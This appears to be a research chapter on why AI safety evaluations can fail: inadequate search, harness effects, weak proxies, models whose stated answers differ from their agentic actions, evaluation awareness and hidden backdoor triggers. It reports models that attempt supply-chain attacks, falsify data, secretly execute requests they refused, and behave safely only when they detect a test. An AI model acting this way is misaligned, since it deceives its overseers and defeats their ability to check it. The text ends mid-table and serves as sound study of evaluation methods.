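Even with representative inputs, evaluators may fail to bring out what a model can or will do. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training they use to bring it out. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true before a failure to elicit something dangerous counts as evidence of safety, including that the evaluators searched well enough and that a model which fails an easier task will also fail the dangerous one. When evaluators ask a model how it would behave, they must also assume that its answers match its actions.

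### Adequate search

The adequate-search assumption is that if evaluators could not get a model to do something, nobody else will.

OpenAI relies on this assumption when it presents a test result as a reason for trust. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The announcement says users can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment. But AISI had found a setting in which Astra attempted a supply-chain attack in 12 percent of runs. Both results can be correct because the tests used different scenarios, but Astra's rate of zero holds only for the cases OpenAI tried.

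A stable failure rate does not justify this assumption unless failures also cluster where the searchers look. In the earlier red-teaming example, with 10 failures scattered at random among a million inputs, a team that tries 10,000 will probably find none. If other people later try 500,000 of the remaining inputs, they have a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one. If each failure instead had an independent, even chance of being among the team's 10,000 inputs, the failure rate would still be 10 in a million, but the team's chance of missing all ten would drop to 1 in 1,024. If the failures were all of a kind the team never thinks of, the team would miss every one.

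A fixed list of prompts is an especially limited way to search for unsafe behavior, because a real attacker can react to each refusal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites several studies in which methods that adapt to a model's replies succeeded particularly often in longer conversations. One had a 56 percent success rate against GPT-4, higher than other methods at the time. Another averaged more than 80 percent within ten rounds on models such as GPT-4o. Current models may resist these methods better, but passing a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence that a model will resist attackers who adapt.

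The assumption is easier to defend for misuse by outsiders than for harm that a model might cause on its own. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators more access than the public will get, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. If evaluators fail even with these advantages, attackers without them probably will too. When the model itself might cause the harm, there is no human attacker to compare evaluators with, so they would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way for evaluators to show that they have done this, because there may be better methods they don't know about, or the model may underperform on purpose.

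### One model on two harnesses

A *harness* is the software that passes inputs to a model and carries out its actions, and the choice of harness can greatly change a result. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

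On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
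|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than on the first at maximum effort. A maximum-effort run also cost less on the second harness, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 on the first.

The harness limited the scores in the first column, so they would have misled an evaluator looking for the limit of Astra's ability. The score rose by only eight points from high to maximum effort, which could easily look like the approach to a ceiling somewhere below 70 percent. When extra effort stops raising a score, evaluators have evidence that they have exhausted one method, but other methods may still do much better.

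ARC Prize treats both scores as valid for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score matters more for a claim that a model cannot do something, because users get those features too.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent with the two settings enabled. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has a commercial interest in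 higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

Puzzle games are harmless, and a gap this large may be unusual. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, describes a case more relevant to safety. An experimental *scaffold* (software that gives a model tools, memory or a way of organizing its work) produced a 427-fold speedup on a task with a 100-fold threshold. Anthropic's evaluators found this before outsiders did. If they had tried only weaker scaffolds, they might have reported that the model stayed below the threshold.

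### Ordered capability

Evaluators usually can't let a model attempt the harm they are worried about, so they give it a safer *proxy task* instead. The ordered-capability assumption is that no model can do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy:

(can do the dangerous task) ⇒ (can do the proxy task).

If a dangerous task requires the skill that a proxy tests, a model that fails the proxy cannot do the task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single unanticipated route to the dangerous outcome invalidates this inference. Suppose a model succeeds at the proxy with probability p and achieves the dangerous outcome without the tested skill with probability a. Its chance of achieving that outcome is at most p + a, but the test measures only p. If p is 2 percent and a is 20 percent, the model fails the proxy 98 percent of the time but could achieve the dangerous outcome up to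 22 percent of the time.

Failure also has to mean more than a low success rate. A model that succeeds at a proxy in 2 percent of independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If one success is enough to cause harm and nobody limits the attempts, a 2 percent success rate does not amount to inability.

Google DeepMind made an argument of this type in the *safety case* it published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) summarize DeepMind's argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. It runs roughly as follows.

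1. To cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on proxy tasks for these abilities.
3. It therefore lacks at least one of them and cannot cause severe harm in this way.

The argument depends on two assumptions about ordered capability: that a model with the two abilities must pass the proxy tasks, and that a model that causes severe harm must have both abilities.

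Barrett and colleagues rated the evidence for each link. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They gave the same ratings for situational awareness. They also could not tell which tools and memory the tested system had, or how these compared with what the model would have inside Google. If employees gave the model more tools or memory than the tested system had, the adequate-search assumption could fail as well.

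They disputed the first step by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

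The CrowdStrike case is the stronger of the two because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents in which one bad change got past ordinary oversight and did great damage. They undermine the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, but they do not show that a model which failed DeepMind's tests could recognize such an opportunity and exploit it deliberately.

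The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it as research. They also note that an inability argument will hold only for a limited time, because developers are working to improve many of the abilities the model is said to lack.

Recent system cards suggest that such claims are becoming harder to make. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 and added that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. Comparing a model with an earlier one also relies on ordering, and any mistake in the earlier judgment carries over.

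### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models

Evaluators judge which tasks are easier mostly from human experience, but models only partly share the human ranking of difficulty. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a word puzzle whose solutions include "loll". On average, 83.4 percent of people found the word, while models missed it 98.3 percent of the time. Models also agreed more with each other about which puzzles were difficult than any of them agreed with people.

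The order can also fail in the other direction. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected these items by hand and found no single cause. Models still generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. However, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that human and model difficulty diverge as models do more reasoning. A human difficulty ranking may therefore be least reliable for the models that reason most.

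Capabilities sometimes appear out of order because an evaluation failed to elicit them. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, yet scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who took the ARC-AGI-3 games as a proxy for advanced reasoning would have concluded that the model could not do research mathematics. Part of the discrepancy was due to the harness. Failing a proxy test is therefore evidence of inability only if the evaluators searched adequately for ways to get the model to pass.

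A good proxy tests something the dangerous task requires. Word puzzles are not a counterexample to such proxies, because solving one puzzle is not a step toward solving another. If a plan depends on reading a certain file, a model that can't open the file can't carry out that plan. It is hard to show that every plan depends on reading the file. Barnett and Thiergart think misuse experts might be able to show this kind of dependence for human attackers, whose methods the experts understand. But Barnett and Thiergart don't see how to show it for autonomous systems, which might exploit weaknesses in ways that no human would.

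Evaluators can at least check how well a proxy predicts results on related tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are and requiring a proxy to predict results on similar tasks before anyone applies it more widely. It gives the example of requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. That is a modest requirement, and evaluators can usually check it only on tasks that are safe to run, so they would still have to assume that the relationship holds for dangerous tasks.

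Forecasts about future models also require the easier ability to appear before the dangerous one, and early enough for evaluators to notice and respond. Barnett and Thiergart warn that both might appear together if they have a common cause.

### From answers to actions

The third assumption is that what a model says it would do predicts what it does as an *agent*, a system that pursues a task by using tools and reacting to the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young examine this assumption in their March 2026 critique of questionnaire-style assessments. In these tests, the model reads a few sentences describing a situation and answers what is right or how it would act, usually by choosing from a list of options. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model is a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe.

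Such inferences assume what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call *scaffold-generalization*, which means that a model's responses to descriptions of situations carry over to its behavior in real ones when it works inside a relevant scaffold. The TrustLLM paper presents its results as a comprehensive study of trustworthiness. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, it mentions that tool use raises new concerns but gives no general warning that results for a model may not apply to agents built on it.

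They argue that an agent's situation differs from a questionnaire in four respects:

- **Inputs.** An agent may have to piece together the important facts from emails, files and chat messages. A questionnaire usually states them.
- **Outputs.** An agent can combine many small actions that each look harmless, whereas a questionnaire often offers two or three complete options.
- **Interaction.** An agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts over many steps.
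- **Internal processing.** The scaffold prompts the model to plan, and may give it memory from earlier steps.

These differences make the assumption doubtful but do not show how often it fails, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary. In one experiment they cite as part of that evidence, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

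One proposed way to validate a questionnaire is to give it to models that researchers have trained to have a dangerous tendency. If the questionnaire fails to identify these models, it does not measure that tendency. If it identifies many different models of this kind, across several scaffolds and situations, evaluators have some reason to trust it on new models, though not on models that hide the tendency.

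### How large the gap is

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared refusals in chat with tool use. They wrote matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, some for plain chat and some for a model with tools. A program then checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or bypassing an approval. These are the results with ordinary prompts:

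| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% |

Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with explicit safety reminders reduced the gap in every model, from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen. The versions for tool use named specific tools, so some of the difference may come from wording. None of the five models is a frontier model.

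A model can even refuse a request in its text while carrying it out with a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found 219 such cases across six models, even though the system prompt stressed safety. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a judge model put 8.57 percent of cases with a substantive tool call into this category. The share was 50 percent for Llama-4-Scout and about 1 percent for GPT-4.1. Three newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made no substantive tool calls, so this share can't be calculated for them.

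One likely cause is that questions describe a danger that the model would have to notice for itself in a real task. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the hazard became apparent only from information on different pages. When the researchers left the pages unchanged but added one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction, harmful actions fell to between 1.1 and 22.0 percent for the general-purpose open models. These agents could recognize the harm when someone described it but often did not work it out for themselves, and a questionnaire that supplies the description would miss this.

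The gap also depends on how developers train a model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked models which option a person in a scenario should choose, and separately put the models in that person's position. In one scenario, a hospital will get a bonus only if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes, and the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B judged that the person should report the true figure, but entered 29 minutes itself in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five. Llama-3.1-8B also showed a gap, but three other models did not, including one with the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but different later training. The models "acted" by choosing from a list, and had to choose without reasoning first. Reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced the gap, so agents that deliberate may do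 better.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found a small gap between what models professed and what they did. All runs of three models professed strong commitment to a policy, but between 2.9 and 6.2 percent then violated it under pressure. Since every run gave nearly the same answer, an operator could not use the answers to tell which runs would violate the policy.

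Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behavior. They ran 12 model configurations, including frontier models, on nine evaluations and asked each model how often it would misbehave or give way in different conditions. The table shows the average correlation between several kinds of prediction and the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

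| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

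The best predictor in the table did not require questioning any model. Models also estimated lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar cite earlier studies in which stated values did predict behavior in specific settings, so an evaluator might still validate a narrow questionnaire. Their results suggest comparing the questionnaire's results with other models' behavior, because a model's answers can appear to reflect self-knowledge when they describe AI assistants in general.

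In tests of actions, a model may appear safe only because it does very little. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Command-R called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. In *SEAM*, a version of GPT-6.1 took the harmful action in 0.2 percent of runs but ran out of steps in 93 percent. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) therefore recommends giving a model credit for safety only when it could have acted and chose the safe option. A model that does no harm because it is incompetent may become harmful when it improves or gets a better harness.

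### Stating and defending the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation based on evaluations require developers to publish the assumptions they rely on and justify each one, with independent experts reviewing the justifications. For high-risk systems, they would halt development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They still want developers to run evaluations when the assumptions lack support, because a test can reveal a danger even when they are unsupported. They object only to using the results to argue that a system is safe.

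Some developers publish part of this already. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for setting out its argument openly and listing some ways it could fail, but object that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company's policy now puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail capability thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, which Anthropic publishes in regular reports. These reports can include the assumptions behind a judgment, but publishing them is not enough to meet Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, which also includes outside review and consequences for inadequate justification.

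The main objection is that nobody can currently justify some of these assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. Under a strict version of their rule, a developer that relied on evaluations to rule out autonomous harm could not continue. They accept that consequence, but a critic could reply that a requirement nobody can meet will lead to either a ban or formulaic justifications. Review is also slow compared with the pace of releases. Six people spent a total of about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case, which covered one round of comments on one argument.

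The objection is weaker if developers must report how well an assumption is supported rather than prove it. They can publish results from several harnesses, as ARC Prize does, measure how well a proxy predicts other tasks, or test a questionnaire on models with known faults. A regulator would then have to decide how much support is enough for a given level of harm, and could set a higher standard for a model that acts on its own than for one that only answers questions.

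## Limits that remain without the uniform prior

Representative inputs, a thorough search and a well-chosen proxy task are of little use if a model behaves well only in tests. Evaluators therefore also assume that, given the same request, a model is as likely to behave unsafely in a test as in real use. Rejecting the uniform prior doesn't support this assumption, because an evaluator can be confident that a model's behavior follows simple patterns without knowing whether behaving safely only in tests is one of them.

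A fixed model's output depends only on its input and on the random numbers used to choose its words, so a test that reproduced everything the model receives in real use would also reproduce its behavior. Its behavior can differ systematically between tests and real use only if something in the input differs and the model responds to that difference. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines evaluation awareness broadly enough to cover any such response. A model may have overfitted to the usual format of safety tests, or it may pursue different goals when it detects a test. The evaluator would see the same passing results in either case.

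### Always safe, or safe when tested

Suppose an evaluator considers two hypotheses: the model is always safe, or it is safe when tested and unsafe otherwise. Both predict that every test will be clean, so clean tests don't change the odds between them. An evaluator who starts at 9 to 1 in favor of "always safe" is still at 9 to 1 after ten million clean tests. In the earlier mixture calculation, about a hundred clean tests overturned near-certainty in the uniform prior, but only because that prior predicted failures. The "safe when tested" hypothesis predicts no failures during testing, and neither does the hypothesis that the model is like Arvan's, which stays honest until it has real power.

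The tie depends on perfect recognition. Suppose the second model recognizes each test with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and acts unsafely whenever it doesn't. The chance that it passes 1,000 tests is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004.

A clean record of that length multiplies the odds in favor of "always safe" by about 23,000. An evaluator who started at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the second model would end at about 23 to 1 in favor of "always safe".

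More generally, if a model recognizes a test with probability q and acts unsafely in a share u of the tests it misses, it passes n tests with probability [1 − (1 − q)u]^n. For 1,000 tests this gives:

| Chance of recognizing a test | Clean record if unsafe in every missed test | Clean record if unsafe in 1 of 100 missed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 × 10^−46 | 37% |
| 99% | 0.004% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 99% |
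| 99.99% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a model misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognize that it is being tested, testing is uninformative only if the model recognizes nearly every test. A model that seldom misbehaves will probably have a clean record even if it is fairly poor at recognizing tests.

The calculation also assumes that the model recognizes each test independently, but tests built from the same template share the features that give them away. If 1,000 tests come from ten templates, and the model recognizes either all of a template's tests (with probability 0.99) or none of them, its chance of a clean record is 0.99^10, or 90 percent. Adding templates would help the evaluator far more than adding tests.

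A model could also avoid missing tests by treating anything slightly suspicious as one. Suppose it computes a suspicion score for each input, and the scores of tests and real inputs follow two bell curves of equal width whose centers are two standard deviations apart. A cutoff halfway between the centers would classify 84 percent of inputs correctly. With a cutoff so low that only one test in 9,500 scores below it, the model has a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests and still acts unsafely on about 4.4 percent of real inputs, even though it mistakes the rest for tests.

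Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behavior can diverge. Let V be the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of behavior. Let I be the information, in natural-logarithm units, that the input carries about which of the two settings the model is in, when both are equally likely. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.005, which is roughly enough to tell tests from real use 55 percent of the time, a model that never misbehaves in tests can misbehave in at most 10 percent of real cases. Realistic tests therefore limit how often such a model can misbehave in real use, but the limit may still be too high. In OpenAI's most realistic simulations of coding sessions, a judge model picked out the real session in 50.5 percent of pairs. A tested model that could do no better might still misbehave in no simulated sessions and in up to 1 percent of real ones, or 1,000 per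 100,000, which is more than any of the GPT-5.4 rates given earlier. The tested model might also be better than the judge at spotting a simulation.

### Failures that tests miss in structured classes

Several papers from 2026 prove that evaluators can't rule out hidden failures even when they know a lot about the kind of model they are testing.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* compares a safe model with one that becomes unsafe when a trigger is present. The trigger occurs in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of real ones, and it raises the average harm by L. The paper assumes that the two models behave identically without the trigger and that the evaluator never sees inputs from real use. With probability (1 − ε)^m, m random tests all miss the trigger, and the evaluator then has the same record for both models. Their real harm differs by at least δL, so any estimate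 must be off by at least half of that for one of them. The paper's bound is somewhat more conservative. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If the trigger occurs in one test input in 10,000 but in 20 percent of real ones, and always leads to harm, an evaluator's estimate from 1,000 tests will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognize tests. The paper's example is a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. More tests help if the trigger isn't too rare. If it occurs in one test input in 1,000, then 2,996 random tests are enough for a 95 percent chance of encountering it.

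The corresponding theorem for evaluators who choose their own tests is much weaker. In its construction, the trigger is scattered over the inputs so irregularly that earlier results don't help in choosing the next test. But a trigger scattered like this is, on average, no more common in real use than in tests. The guaranteed minimum error is therefore only (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 2 in 100,000 when ε is one in 10,000, L is 1 and the evaluator runs 1,000 tests. An evaluator who always reported zero risk would be off by 1 in 10,000 on average.

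The paper uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is rare in tests of any kind but constant in use. Each input consists of a text and a code, and the model is unsafe if a secret function turns the code into the text. Someone with the key can produce a matching code for any text. An evaluator who lacks the key and can't compute the function has practically no chance of finding a match in any feasible number of tests. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also requires a key holder on the deployment side, so it fits a planted backdoor better than a failure ordinary users would run into.

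Santos-Grueiro asks whether tests can establish what lies behind a model's behavior. The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions, that a model's behavior can depend on signals of being tested, and that two hypotheses about the model's alignment agree on all the observed interactions but differ elsewhere. No test confined to those interactions can then distinguish the hypotheses. This conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption, which already supplies the indistinguishable pair. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. Two examples show what such a pair of hypotheses might look like.

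In a simulated grid, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Guardrails mark the safe path in every test layout but in only half of the layouts in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another avoids it only where there are enough guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In use, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent. More tests of the same kind would not have distinguished the agents, but a handful of layouts without guardrails would have, because the second agent must have failed in nearly all of those.

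For the other example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to answer every request with a "refuse" label if the system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label if it announced deployment. On new requests, the model chose the intended label every time. One objection is that training tends to produce simple functions and would therefore avoid such conditional behavior. Santos-Grueiro responds that ordinary fine-tuning produced it easily.

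But those examples required the switch, so they don't show that training would also produce one when every example rewards safe behavior. The switch was also brittle. In 1,440 cases with reworded announcements of deployment, the model answered "comply" once and "refuse" 501 times, and gave neither label in the rest. A model like this would be unsafe only when the wording almost exactly matched what it had learned.

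Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study failures that occupy a small part of the input space. Their models are Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, with n yes-or-no inputs and a limited number of gates. The evaluator wants to estimate how many of the 2^n possible inputs lead to failure, and the estimate may be off by at most M. Wu and colleagues prove that no method using T tests can do this with probability 2/3 for every such circuit if

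T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

The proof treats each input as a binary number and compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails on a stretch of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random point. The T tests hit this stretch with probability at most 1/4. If they miss it, the evaluator sees no failures from either circuit, and no estimate can be within M of both 0 and 2M + 1. Limiting the circuit's size doesn't help, because two comparisons are enough to check whether an input lies in the stretch.

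With 40 inputs and a million tests, an evaluator can't reliably distinguish a circuit with no failures from one with 274,877. Those 274,877 failures are only about one input in four million, so the theorem is compatible with the guarantees for random sampling, which don't ensure that a million tests will detect a rate that low. The theorem matters when even one failure is unacceptable or when users' inputs cluster in the stretch where the circuit fails.

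A preference for simple functions doesn't rule out these circuits either. Specifying one starting point among about a trillion takes 40 bits, so if each bit halves the probability, any particular circuit of this type is very improbable. But there are about a trillion of them, so their combined probability is about what a single circuit would have without the 40-bit penalty. An evaluator can therefore disregard a failure at any given arbitrary place, but not the possibility of a failure somewhere.

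Other restrictions on the model make testing conclusive. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of certain yes-or-no features of the input are "yes". If a model's failures follow a parity function, it either never fails or fails on exactly half of all inputs. If it fails on half, 20 random tests would miss every failure only about once in a million times.

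They also prove an encouraging result about testing for several groups of users. If the groups send entirely different inputs, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of groups. But if no group sends any input more than twice as often as a shared test source does, and the evaluator knows these frequencies, one set of tests can be reweighted to serve every group. The number of tests needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

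None of these impossibility results averages over all safety functions. Each relies on a safe model and an unsafe one that produce the same record, so the evaluator will be wrong about at least one of them. The results resemble the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem, except that the bad case lies within a restricted class of models. Some of the proofs assign half the weight to the safe model and half to the unsafe ones, but only to show that a bad case exists.

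An evaluator doesn't have to adopt those weights. In the example where the trigger occurs in 20 percent of real inputs, suppose the evaluator gives the unsafe model a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the tests can't distinguish the two models, the expected rate of harm is 0.02 percent, compared with 10 percent under equal weights. Clean test results still count against every model that would have failed the tests.

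### How probable such models are

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions of this kind. Researchers have repeatedly trained models to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears, which proves that such models can exist but not that they arise unintentionally. Nobody chose the Python-format trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found, so it is closer to an accident, but the researchers had deliberately put harmful examples into the training data.

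A model that is safe only in tests must be able to distinguish tests from real use and behave differently as a result. Astra often mentioned being evaluated in Apollo's tests, which is direct evidence of the ability. It is hard to estimate from these mentions how often Astra recognizes a test, because a model can recognize one without saying so and can mention the possibility without being convinced.

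Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one of Apollo's tasks. Its falsification rate in runs it didn't recognize as tests depends on how many such runs there were. If it recognized half of the runs and all 17 falsifications occurred in the other half, that rate would be 0.34 percent, twice the overall rate. If it silently recognized 99 percent of the runs, the same 17 cases would come from the 100 unrecognized ones, a rate of 17 percent. An evaluator can't determine which of these is closer to the truth by counting how often Astra mentions being tested.

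Whether a model's behavior depends on recognizing a test is harder to measure. An evaluator could compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but the details that make a scenario look artificial may also change how likely the model is to misbehave. A model that suspects a test may also behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it concludes that no real person will be harmed.

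OpenAI's comparisons of forecasts with the behavior of released models are somewhat reassuring, but they concern fairly common kinds of misbehavior in chat. A model that misbehaved only when it had a rare opportunity to do serious damage could match all of those forecasts.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model's weights and the program that runs them completely determine its safety function. An evaluator who has both therefore has all the information needed to work out the function's value on every untested input, but that information is very hard to interpret.

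Evaluators cannot run a model on every input, so the alternative is a mathematical proof about its weights. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment over an open-ended set of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

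For ReLU networks, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties is NP-complete. All known methods for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. The stronger claim that no program could decide the question applies only to idealized architectures capable of any computation. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly of this type, because their context and numerical precision are limited.

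The paper's other argument, about testing on finitely many inputs, fails for someone who can read the weights. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that exceeds a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a tester may easily miss the difference. Agarwal claims that even a verifier with unlimited computing power would face this problem. But the threshold is the system's only parameter, so anyone who can read the weights can look it up.

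An evaluator can't verify that a large network is safe by checking a single number. Existing tools can verify some properties of small networks exactly, but this may take exponential time. They can also quickly certify a limited region of inputs, without establishing what happens on other inputs. An evaluator would also need a mathematical definition of unsafe behavior. Intel's engineers had such a definition for correct division, but nobody has one for whether a paragraph deceives its reader.

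Evaluators can settle for partial evidence from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and indicates whether some condition is present. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* shows how to estimate the frequency of a trigger from an imperfect probe. If the probe flags a share a of ordinary inputs by mistake, detects a share s of those with the trigger, and flags a share f of all inputs in real use, the trigger's true share is

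(f − a)/(s − a).

If a detector has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a 90 percent detection rate, and it flags 5.85 percent of inputs, then the trigger occurs in 1 percent of inputs. But if the false-alarm rate on users' inputs is really 5.85 percent, the same data are consistent with no triggers.

This method avoids the bounds on black-box testing, but it requires samples from real use, which an evaluator usually lacks before release. It also requires knowing how well the probe detects the trigger, which can't be measured for an unknown trigger because there are no examples of it. Trusting a probe on a new kind of failure means extrapolating from the examples used to build it, much as a behavioral evaluator extrapolates from tested inputs.

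The paper also gives a sample size for estimating the total risk, but that result depends on a faulty correction formula. Suppose 10 percent of inputs contain a trigger that always leads to harm, the other inputs never lead to harm, and a probe classifies each kind correctly 90 percent of the time. The formula estimates the rate of harm on triggered inputs at 56 percent, but the true rate is 100 percent.

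Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models that pass behavioral tests and a probe but are easy to turn harmful. They fine-tuned three small open models to refuse harmful requests under normal conditions but comply when the researchers added a fixed vector to the activations of one middle layer. The vector was only 6 percent as large as that layer's usual activations. Neither refusal rates nor a set of standard jailbreaks consistently separated the altered models from the originals. A probe trained on the originals to tell refusals from compliant answers also gave almost identical scores for both.

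Differences between the models appeared when the researchers interfered with them. The first row below gives results without interference. The next two give the share of harmful requests the models answered while the researchers disturbed the same middle layer, one with an optimized attack and the other with a push in a direction associated with harmful behavior. The last row gives the number of harmful fine-tuning steps before a model complied with 80 percent of requests.

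| Measure | Gemma 2 2B, original | Gemma 2 2B, altered | Llama 3.2 3B, original | Llama 3.2 3B, altered | Qwen 2.5 3B, original | Qwen 2.5 3B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered normally | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
| Answered under an optimized attack | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
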